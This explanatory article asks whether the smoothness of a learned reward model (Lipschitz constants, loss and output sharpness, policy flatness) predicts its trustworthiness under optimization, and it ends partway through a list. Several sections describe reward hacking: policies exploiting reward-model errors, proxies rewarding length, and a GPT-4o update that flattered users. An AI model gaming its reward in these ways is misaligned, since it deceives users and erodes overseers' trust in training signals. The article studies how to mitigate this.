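# Is the smoothness of a learned reward function a meaningful measure of its trustworthiness?

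## What is a learned reward function, and how does it fail under optimization?

A learned reward function scores an AI system's behaviour by standards learned from data instead of a hand-written rule. It is nearly always a neural network, and the data are usually human judgments ("this answer is better than that one") or recordings of an expert doing the task. Developers then train the system to earn high scores. They use learned reward functions because many qualities they want, such as helpfulness or tact, are easy to recognize but very hard to write as a formula.

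A learned reward function's scores only approximate the judgments they are based on, and a system trained hard to raise those scores tends to end up with behaviour for which the approximation is poor. Some researchers try to prevent this by making the function smooth, so that a small change in behaviour can make only a small change in the score. Whether smoothness is worth measuring depends on how these functions fail, which depends on how people build and use them.

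### Learning a score from comparisons

The best-known use of learned reward functions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. This network is the reward model, and $r(x,y)$ is its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

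The annotators never supplied any numbers, so something has to connect scores to choices. That something is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a probability. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative log probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice, averaged over the data.

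Suppose the model scores two responses at 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first with probability 0.73. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the annotator prefers the first response and 1.31 if the annotator prefers the second. In the second case, training will push the two scores towards each other and perhaps past each other. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and losses. Comparisons can determine only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress, and the zero point is arbitrary.

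### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the system that developers train to score well, here the language model that writes the responses. In reinforcement learning the policy writes, the reward model scores, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards whatever scored highly. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically the language model as it stood before this stage:

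$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which optimization has changed each response's probability, taken over responses sampled from the optimized policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the optimized policy is identical to the original.

The exact solution to this problem multiplies the reference probability of every response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. One extra point of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 when $\tau = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\tau = 0.1$. The multiplier is the same even if the reward model awarded the point by mistake.

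Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. The usual formula for the resulting KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Much of the work on smooth rewards comes from two settings outside language modelling, with rather different dynamics. One is adversarial imitation, which *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced as a way to learn a task from an expert's example. A discriminator network learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy earns reward by fooling it. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives a typical reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the action is the expert's. An action at $D = 0.5$ earns 0.69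 and one at $D = 0.99$ earns 4.6, and the reward grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1. The two networks train in alternation, so a trick that fools the discriminator soon appears in its training data.

Offline design optimization has no such correction. An engineer has a fixed table of designs and their measured performance (proteins and their brightness, say) and cannot take new measurements. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common approach in which the engineer fits a neural network, called a surrogate, to the table and then changes a design step by step in whatever direction most increases the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate stays fixed throughout. The search soon leaves the region that the table covers, which can lead to what the review calls "objective hacking".

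### The proxy and gold experiment

All these settings have a proxy reward, the learned score that the optimizer receives, and a true reward, the quality that score is meant to represent. Overoptimization, which many authors call reward hacking, means raising the proxy until the true reward stalls or falls. It happens even in commercial products, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The updated model praised nearly anything users told it. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, recounts the company's explanation that a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other rewards, while the offline benchmarks looked good.

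Measuring the effect requires scoring many responses with the true reward, and human raters are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher in each pair. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy without using the gold scores, by best-of-n and by PPO (with no KL penalty in most runs), and scored the results with both models.

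The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then dropped. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs how quickly they shrink, with separate values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only later tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is stronger evidence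 for the formula than a fit to existing data.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was no better with the KL penalty than without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

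If the proxy equaled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for lucky noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. The observed drop in the gold score therefore needs another cause, and the researchers mostly attribute it to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This error is smooth, because the proxy score keeps rising gradually with length.

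The design captures the gap between the proxy and its labels but, as its authors point out, leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. The GPT-4o episode probably reflects the second gap at least partly, since real users supplied the clicks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still followed this design, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity only from about 2.5 to 3.6, so adding data alone is a slow way to protect against overoptimization.

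### What "trustworthy" means

Here, a reward function is trustworthy to the extent that it stays accurate on the outputs that optimization against it produces. Liu and colleagues arrive at much the same standard, that the reward model should be reliable in the regions the optimizer will explore. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, formalize this standard by computing the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses from the current policy, whereas ordinary training uses pairs from the initial policy. A reward model's trustworthiness therefore depends on the optimization applied to it. For example, the same network might be reliable for choosing the best of 16 responses but not the best of 60,000.

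Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning the share of human choices, kept out of training, that the model ranks correctly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can do well on its data and still lead to a bad policy. A sufficiently low average error does guarantee a good policy, but for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions that still allow a bad one, and the usual penalties on the policy do not remove the problem. Suppose one style of harmful answer makes up 1 in 100,000 of the training responses, and the reward model overrates it by 100 points. That adds only 0.001 to the average error, too little to notice, but a policy that optimizes hard may produce little else. In his online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers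 with a cat emoji in place of every space. He also concedes that this is a worst-case analysis and that deep learning often does better.

Experiments suggest that a reward model's held-out accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. These correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality, because the models differed mainly in the amount of label noise in their training data, which accuracy should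 detect well. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the policy.

Which of two reward models looks better can also depend on when in training they are compared. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares an off-the-shelf language model judge with one that was trained further for judging. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy trained with the specialized judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but later fell to 501, below the other policy's 542 at the same step. Comparing only the peaks would have missed this reversal. When the judges answered directly, the policy trained with the specialized judge stayed ahead throughout.

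### Errors as narrow spikes

Because held-out accuracy leaves so much out, developers need another property of the reward function that they can check before optimizing. Smoothness is a candidate because the errors that optimization exploits may lie at sharp peaks in the reward function. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often amounts to exploiting such peaks in the proxy, as when a language model acting as judge gives a high mark to a wrong answer because of a formatting quirk. In design optimization, Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, blame the "highly non-smooth nature" of deep networks for designs that the surrogate greatly overrates. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, go further and say that a local limit on how fast the reward can change is necessary for their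 kind of imitation learning to perform well.

An example shows why smoothness might prevent exploitable errors. Suppose an ordinary response deserves a score of 1 and gets it, while the same response with an odd string of characters at the end also deserves about 1 but gets 6. The learned score rises five points over a tiny distance while the true quality hardly changes. If the score could change by no more than, say, half a point over that distance, the reward model could give the variant a 6 only if it also gave the ordinary response at least 5.5. An error that large on an ordinary response would show up in the held-out comparisons. If exploitable errors are narrow spikes of this sort, a smooth function cannot contain them.

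## What does it mean for a reward function to be smooth?

A reward function is smooth in the everyday sense if a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. It is rough if, for example, adding an odd string to the end of a response raises the score by five points. Much of the literature on smooth rewards instead looks at what happens when researchers perturb the weights of the reward model or the policy, rather than the response. These measures all have names like "smoothness", "flatness" and "sharpness", but a reward function can look good by one and bad by another.

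### Sensitivity to the input

From here on, $x$ stands for the reward model's whole input, prompt and response together. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in score to change in input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(r) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|r(x) - r(x')|}{d(x,x')}$$

The researcher chooses how to measure the distance $d$ between inputs. If the Lipschitz constant is 6, the rewards for two inputs one unit apart can differ by at most 6 points. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, study the local version, which considers only inputs in a given region. The local version is often more useful for a reward function, since an abrupt change in reward does no harm in a region that no policy ever reaches.

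The input gradient norm, $\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$, is the slope at a single point. For ordinary networks, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm over all inputs, so one steep spot makes the constant large even if the slope at typical responses is tiny.

Both numbers depend on how distance is measured. Suppose a reward is the sum of 1,000 input coordinates. Raising every coordinate by 1 raises the reward by 1,000. The input moves 31.6 units in Euclidean distance, so the ratio of reward change to distance is 31.6. If distance is instead the largest change in any coordinate, the input moves 1 unit and the ratio is 1,000.

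Choosing a measure of distance is harder for text. A reward model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding. Software can easily compute gradients with respect to embeddings, but almost no points in that space correspond to real tokens. Distance could also be measured by counting edits, but then "These mushrooms are safe to eat" and "These mushrooms are not safe to eat" are only one word apart, though at most one of them deserves a high score. Ackermann and colleagues, whose theory needs a distance between responses, concede that it is difficult to define one for language models. They suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representations, in the hope that these capture meaning.

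Optimization theorists also use "smooth" for a function whose slope changes slowly. A steep straight line is perfectly smooth in that sense, no matter how large its Lipschitz constant is.

### Sharpness in the reward model's weights

Loss sharpness is the largest rise in training loss that a small change in the weights can cause:

$$S_{\text{loss}}(\theta) = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta)$$

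Here $\theta$ is the reward model's weights, $L$ is its training loss (usually the Bradley-Terry loss) and $\rho$ is the maximum length of the perturbation. The responses and the annotators' choices stay fixed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner et al., 2020) introduced a training method based on this quantity, because earlier work had linked flat regions of the loss to better accuracy on new data.

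The link has exceptions. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared image classifiers that all fitted their training data perfectly. A classifier trained with Foret and colleagues' method in large batches ended up in a flatter region than one trained normally in small batches, but it misclassified more test images (6.8% versus 6.2%). On a harder dataset, the error rates were 28.3% and 25.1%.

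The details of the definition also matter. Training against the worst perturbation for each batch of 128 examples improved accuracy substantially, but training against random perturbations, or against the worst perturbation for the whole training set, barely helped. A reported loss sharpness therefore means little unless the researchers state which perturbations they tried and how much data they averaged over.

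Output sharpness leaves out the loss and the labels. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, define it for the surrogates of design optimization as the largest change in the average prediction:

$$S_{\text{out}}(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \Big| \mathbb{E}_x[r_{\theta+\delta}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[r_\theta(x)] \Big| \;\approx\; \rho\, \big\| \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_x[r_\theta(x)] \big\|$$

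The approximation holds for small perturbations and replaces an awkward search with a gradient calculation. Dao and colleagues reason that if some nearby setting of the weights would reproduce the true function, and all nearby settings give similar predictions, then the surrogate's predictions must be close to the true function's. They prefer to measure how sensitive the predictions are to the weights, rather than loss sharpness, because a design search maximizes the predictions and doesn't use the loss.

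Averaging the scores before measuring how much they change is a drawback for a reward model. If a perturbation raised half the scores by five points and lowered the other half by five, it would scramble the rankings, but the measured change would be zero because the average would not move. Raising every score by five would register as a five-point change, even though every comparison between responses would stay the same.

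### Flatness of the policy

Policy flatness concerns the policy's weights $\phi$. The reward model stays frozen, and the researcher measures how far the expected proxy reward $J$ falls:

$$S_{\text{policy}}(\phi) = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} J(\phi) - J(\phi + \epsilon), \qquad J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}[r(x)]$$

Ackermann and colleagues call a maximum of $J$ flat when this drop stays below a chosen limit. The size of the drop depends on both the reward model and the policy, so one reward model will have a different value for each policy that developers train on it.

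To track the drop during training, Ackermann and colleagues tried 32 random perturbations of the policy and kept the largest drop. This is probably far below the true maximum. Their policy had about a billion weights, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the steepest one. By a rough calculation, the largest of 32 random drops is about 1/15,000 of the drop along the steepest direction, if the perturbations have equal length and are small enough that curvature doesn't matter. The measure may still work for comparing different points in training, which is how they used it.

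They also warn that a proxy reward could have maxima that are flat and wrong. Seeking flatness could then cause reward hacking, though they did not see this in their experiments.

### Four numbers for one small network

A network with two weights is enough to show how these quantities come apart:

$$r(x) = w_2 \,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x), \qquad w_1 = 2,\; w_2 = 3$$

The function relu, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The input $x$ is a single number, perhaps a measure of how detailed a response is.

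The score is $6x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 when $x$ is negative. Its steepest slope is 6, so its Lipschitz constant is 6. Multiplying the sizes of the two layers, $2 \times 3$, also gives 6.

At $x = 1$, raising $w_1$ changes the score at a rate of $w_2 x = 3$, and raising $w_2$ changes it at a rate of $w_1 x = 2$. The parameter gradient is $(3, 2)$, with length $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. A weight perturbation of length 0.1 can move the score by about 0.36, which is the output sharpness at this input for $\rho = 0.1$. The input slope is still 6 at other inputs, but the length of the parameter gradient is about 36 at $x = 10$ and about 0.36 at $x = 0.1$.

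Loss sharpness depends on the data as well as the reward function, so the same function can have different sharpness on different data. Suppose the training set is one comparison, between a response with $x = 1$ (score 6) and one with $x = 0$ (score 0). If the annotator preferred the first, the loss is 0.0025, and the worst perturbation of length 0.1 raises it by 0.001. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is 6.0, and the worst perturbation of the same length raises it by 0.36.

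To illustrate policy flatness, suppose a policy has one weight $\phi$ and gives the $x = 1$ response with probability $\sigma(\phi)$ and the $x = 0$ response otherwise. At $\phi = 0$ it gives each response half the time, and lowering $\phi$ by 0.1 reduces expected reward by 0.15 points. At $\phi = 8$ it gives the higher-scoring $x = 1$ response 99.97% of the time, and the same change reduces expected reward by 0.0002 points.

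| Annotator preferred | Policy | Input slope at $x=1$ | Loss sharpness | Output sharpness at $x=1$ | Drop in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | undecided | 6 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| $x=0$ | undecided | 6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| $x=1$ | nearly certain | 6 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.0002 |

The last row suggests some caution about policy flatness. A policy that has settled on one response can look flat regardless of the reward function, because small changes to its weights hardly change what it writes.

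### Methods that limit the input slope

Most methods for limiting a network's slope come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce data such as images, while a second network, the critic, learns to score real examples above generated ones. Adversarial imitation works the same way, with the policy as the generator. In the version that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2017, the gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated examples estimates how far apart the two distributions are. The estimate works only if the critic's Lipschitz constant is bounded, because otherwise the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores.

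They imposed a limit by clipping the weights. After every training update, the algorithm resets any weight above $c$ to $c$ and any weight below $-c$ to $-c$, with $c$ typically around 0.01. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs can then stretch its input by a factor of at most $c\sqrt{mn}$. With $c = 0.01$, the limit is 1 for a layer of 100 by 100 and 10 for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000, so the same setting is much looser in a wide network. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) relay the main complaints about clipping in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, which are that it can make gradients explode or vanish and that it reduces what the network can represent.

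Spectral normalization is more precise. It divides each weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This makes that factor exactly 1. Common activation functions such as ReLU never increase the distance between two inputs, so a chain of normalized layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

Computing $\sigma_1$ exactly is slow for large matrices, so the usual method is power iteration:

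1. Start with a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Multiply it by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, which amplifies whatever part of $v$ lies along the most-stretched direction.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat from step 2.
4. Take the length of $Wv$ as the estimate of $\sigma_1$.

Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged, and the starting vector lies halfway between the two. Power iteration's estimate of the largest stretch is 2.24 at first, 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two. The estimate always approaches the true value from below, so dividing the weights by it too early leaves the layer slightly over the limit. Training code often runs only one round per update and reuses the resulting vector in the next update. This works because the weights change little between updates.

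Normalization shrinks every direction by the same factor, including those already within the limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) develops an alternative called spectral capping, which mainly reduces the singular values that are too large. A normalized relu network may also be unable to reach the full slope its limit allows, because relu discards the negative part of its input at each layer.

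A gradient penalty leaves the weights free and adds a cost for steepness to the training loss. Its two common forms are

$$\text{two-sided: } \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla r(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\big], \qquad \text{one-sided: } \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[\max(0, \|\nabla r(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\hat{x}$ is a sampled input. With $\lambda = 1$, a slope of 3 costs 4 under either form. A slope of 0.2 costs nothing under the one-sided form but 0.64 under the two-sided form, which pushes the function to become steeper there. In a GAN this makes some sense, because the ideal critic has a slope of 1 between suitably matched real and generated examples. It makes less sense for a reward function, which should presumably be almost flat across different wordings of the same answer.

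The choice of points at which the penalty is computed matters as much as its formula. Gulrajani and colleagues, who introduced the two-sided penalty in 2017, pick random points on straight lines between real and generated examples. Other implementations sample the training data. Either way, the penalty directly constrains the slope only at the sampled points, whereas spectral normalization limits the slope everywhere.

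In adversarial imitation, the generated examples come from the current policy, so the sample points shift as the policy changes. For a reward model trained once and then frozen, the sample points stay near the original training data.

### Methods that seek flat regions

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method of Foret and colleagues, targets loss sharpness. For each batch, the algorithm

1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights;
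2. moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest;
3. computes the gradient again at this worse position;
4. goes back to the original weights and updates them with the gradient from step 3.

Each update needs two backpropagation passes instead of one, so it takes roughly twice as long. Foret and colleagues found that $\rho = 0.05$ is a good default.

Step 2 only approximates the worst perturbation, because it follows the gradient in a straight line. Andriushchenko and Flammarion searched more carefully, taking ten smaller steps, but this did not improve test accuracy. They suspect that SAM works by steering training towards solutions that are better for some other reason, which is only sometimes correlated with sharpness. If so, an improvement from SAM would not show that flatness caused it.

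The methods for output sharpness and policy flatness are closely related. Dao and colleagues limit the gradient norm of the surrogate's average prediction. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the policy's squared gradient norm from the reward that the policy maximizes. Differentiating a gradient norm directly would take a lot of computation, so both groups compare gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

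Label smoothing is a different operation, despite its name. It lowers the training target for the probability that the annotator's choice is better, here from 100% to 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes the ideal difference in reward 2.2 points instead of infinite. But the model could still give two almost identical responses rewards that far apart. Foret and colleagues used label smoothing alongside SAM in some of their experiments, as a separate setting.

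Smoothing can also mean spreading a reward over time, for example by giving an agent 1 point at each step of a ten-step task instead of 10 points at the end. This has no direct effect on how sharply the learned score changes with the agent's behaviour.

### Estimating a Lipschitz constant

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is impractical for all but tiny networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with one piece for each possible combination of active and inactive units, and the constant is the slope of the steepest piece. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that finding it is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP.

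Approximation is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, for two common measures of distance and under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the hardness of exact computation to a family of distances. It also showed, under the same conjecture, that checking the linear pieces one by one is close to the best possible general method. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units can have about $3 \times 10^{23}$ pieces, and the embedding of a single token in a modern language model has thousands of coordinates.

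These are worst-case results, and Jordan and Dimakis wrote a program that finds the exact constant for small networks. For larger ones, researchers can only bound it. The product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper bound, because each layer can stretch its input by at most a factor of its largest singular value. The steepest gradient among sampled inputs is a lower bound.

The gap between these bounds can be very large. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks on two-dimensional data, where a fine grid of test points closely approximates the true constant.

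| Layers | Steepest gradient at data points | Grid search | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 33 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 134 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 295 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 19,248 |

The grid estimate less than tripled between four layers and ten, while the product grew almost 600-fold. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. The two-weight network has only one direction, so the product is exact. In a real network the directions mostly don't line up, and the error compounds with every layer. A refined method that accounts for the misalignment reduced the ten-layer bound to 2,463, which is still more than 100 times too high. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, it reduced the bound from 36 million to about 5 million.

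Sampled gradients look much better in this experiment, but sampling detects only the spikes that the samples land on, and a reward function's dangerous spikes may lie away from the training data. Sampling from the optimized policy's responses would be more relevant, but that is possible only after the optimization has happened. Some methods estimate the steepest slope nearby by applying extreme-value statistics to the sampled gradients. According to Luo and colleagues, these estimates are often close but come with no guarantee.

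Automatic differentiation can also give a wrong slope exactly at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the function $x$ as $2x - \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, and the library PyTorch then computes a slope of 2 at zero, where the true slope is 1. Such points are rare enough that this seldom matters in practice.

### Transformers

Most reward models for language are transformers. A transformer's attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the text, with weights that depend on dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

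A simple example with three tokens, whose vectors are the single numbers $0$, $s$ and $-s$, shows why. The first token's dot product with every token is zero, so all three get equal weight and its output is 0. If the first token's value increases slightly, the weights shift towards $s$. In the simplest version of attention, the output then changes at a rate of $\tfrac{2}{3}s^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}$. This rate is 1 for $s = 1$, about 67 for $s = 10$ and about 6,667 for $s = 100$, and it grows without limit as $s$ increases.

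Kim and colleagues note that limiting the size of the inputs restores a finite constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that real input spaces are finite, and so bounded. A language reward model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length therefore has a Lipschitz constant, but it may be far too large to be useful.

Newhouse and colleagues tried to train transformers with small constants. A standard transformer adds each layer's output to its input, which can double the sensitivity each time, even when the layer itself has a constant of 1. Twenty-four such additions could multiply it by about 17 million. To keep the constant small, the researchers replaced the sum with a weighted average, rescaled the attention, removed the usual normalization of activations and limited the weight matrices after every update.

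A small model trained on Shakespeare with a guaranteed bound below 2 reached a lower loss than a published baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Scaling up was much harder. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, the researchers had to train on four times as much text and let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

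That number is surely a huge overestimate of the model's real sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the constrained network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. But a bound of $10^{264}$ is too loose to rule out any spike that a policy might exploit. A reward model outputs only one number, so it might lose less accuracy under a tight bound than a language model does. Its developers still could not start from an ordinary pretrained language model, as they usually do, unless they found a way to impose the bound afterwards without destroying what the model had learned.

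## What could smoothness guarantee about a reward function's errors?

Even if a developer trained a reward model with a small, known Lipschitz constant, its scores could still be wrong. The constant describes only the reward model, and an error is the difference between the reward model and the true reward. To get any guarantee from smoothness, the developer must also assume that the true reward is smooth. The two functions can then diverge only gradually as responses move away from the training data.

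### The nearest-point bound

Let $r$ be the proxy reward, $r^*$ the true reward and $e = r - r^*$ the error. The proxy has Lipschitz constant $L_1$ and the true reward has Lipschitz constant $L_2$, under the same measure of distance $d$. Between a training response $x_i$ and a new response $x$, the proxy changes by at most $L_1 d(x,x_i)$ and the true reward by at most $L_2 d(x,x_i)$. In the worst case they change in opposite directions, so

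$$|e(x)| \le |e(x_i)| + (L_1 + L_2)\, d(x, x_i)$$

Suppose the error at the training response is 0.1, both constants are 2 and the distance is 0.5. The error at the new response is then at most $0.1 + (2+2) \times 0.5 = 2.1$, so a new response that scores 3 must have a true reward of at least 0.9. If the proxy's slope had no limit, the error would have no bound, which is a good argument for smoothing a reward model.

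The developer cannot get the 0.1 directly from comparisons, because comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. The developer would have to shift the proxy by the constant that gives the best fit and then apply the bound.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) uses this inequality to decide where a robot can rely on a learned model of its own motion. In the paper's one-dimensional example, every point in the interval is within 0.36 of a training point, the largest training error is 0.12, and the error's Lipschitz constant is 0.19. The model's error is therefore at most 0.12 + 0.19 × 0.36, or about 0.19, anywhere in the interval. For real planning, the planner accepts only paths that stay inside a "trusted domain", the union of balls around the training points. A cautious developer could likewise ignore a reward model's scores for responses too far from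 its training data.

*Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) gives a construction for approximating a function whose values are known at some points and whose Lipschitz constant is at most $L$. In design optimization, an engineer could use it to score a new design by taking each known design's value, subtracting $L$ times its distance from the new design, and keeping the highest result. The score never exceeds the true value, so a search can't exploit it by finding a design it overrates. It falls short of the true value by at most $2L$ times the distance to the nearest known design. But the highest score always belongs to the best known design, so a search that maximizes the score will never find a better one.

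Denser data would tighten the bound, but only slowly. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) notes that with $m$ evenly spaced points on a line, no method can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of $L/m$. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about twice as many points on a line, and in ten dimensions it takes about 1,000 times as many. Real responses fill only a small part of a reward model's input space, which surely helps, but nobody knows by how much.

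### Why the error's smoothness is what matters

The sum $L_1 + L_2$ is a fallback for when nobody knows how the two functions are related. The tighter version of the bound replaces it with the Lipschitz constant of the error itself, $L_e$, which can lie anywhere between $|L_1 - L_2|$ and $L_1 + L_2$. Suppose the true reward is $2x$, where $x$ is a single number, and compare four proxies:

| Proxy | Proxy's Lipschitz constant | Error's Lipschitz constant | Pairs in the right order |
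|---|---|---|---|
| $2x + 3$ | 2 | 0 | all |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | all |
| $0$ | 0 | 2 | none (all tied) |
| $-2x$ | 2 | 4 | none |

The proxies $2x+3$ and $-2x$ are equally steep everywhere, yet $2x+3$ ranks every pair correctly and $-2x$ reverses every pair. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is harmless under best-of-$n$ sampling, since drawing more samples cannot systematically lower the true reward.

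Smoothing a proxy can also make its error steeper. If the true reward rises by 6 per unit somewhere and the developer caps the proxy's slope at 1, the error must change by at least 5 per unit there. A constant proxy minimizes $L_1 + L_2$, but it does not fit the training data, so the 0.1 in the worked example becomes much larger. Smoothness improves the guarantee only while the reward model still fits the annotators' choices.

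Estimating $L_e$ is hard because it depends on the true reward. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about learned models in general and suggests looking at how steeply the error changes between pairs of data points. Its method also penalizes a plan's distance from the data, which tightens the bound without changing any function's slope.

Knuth and colleagues estimate the constant in four steps:

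1. Sample many pairs of points and record the steepest slope of the error between any pair.
2. Repeat this to collect many such maxima.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to the maxima and check the fit.
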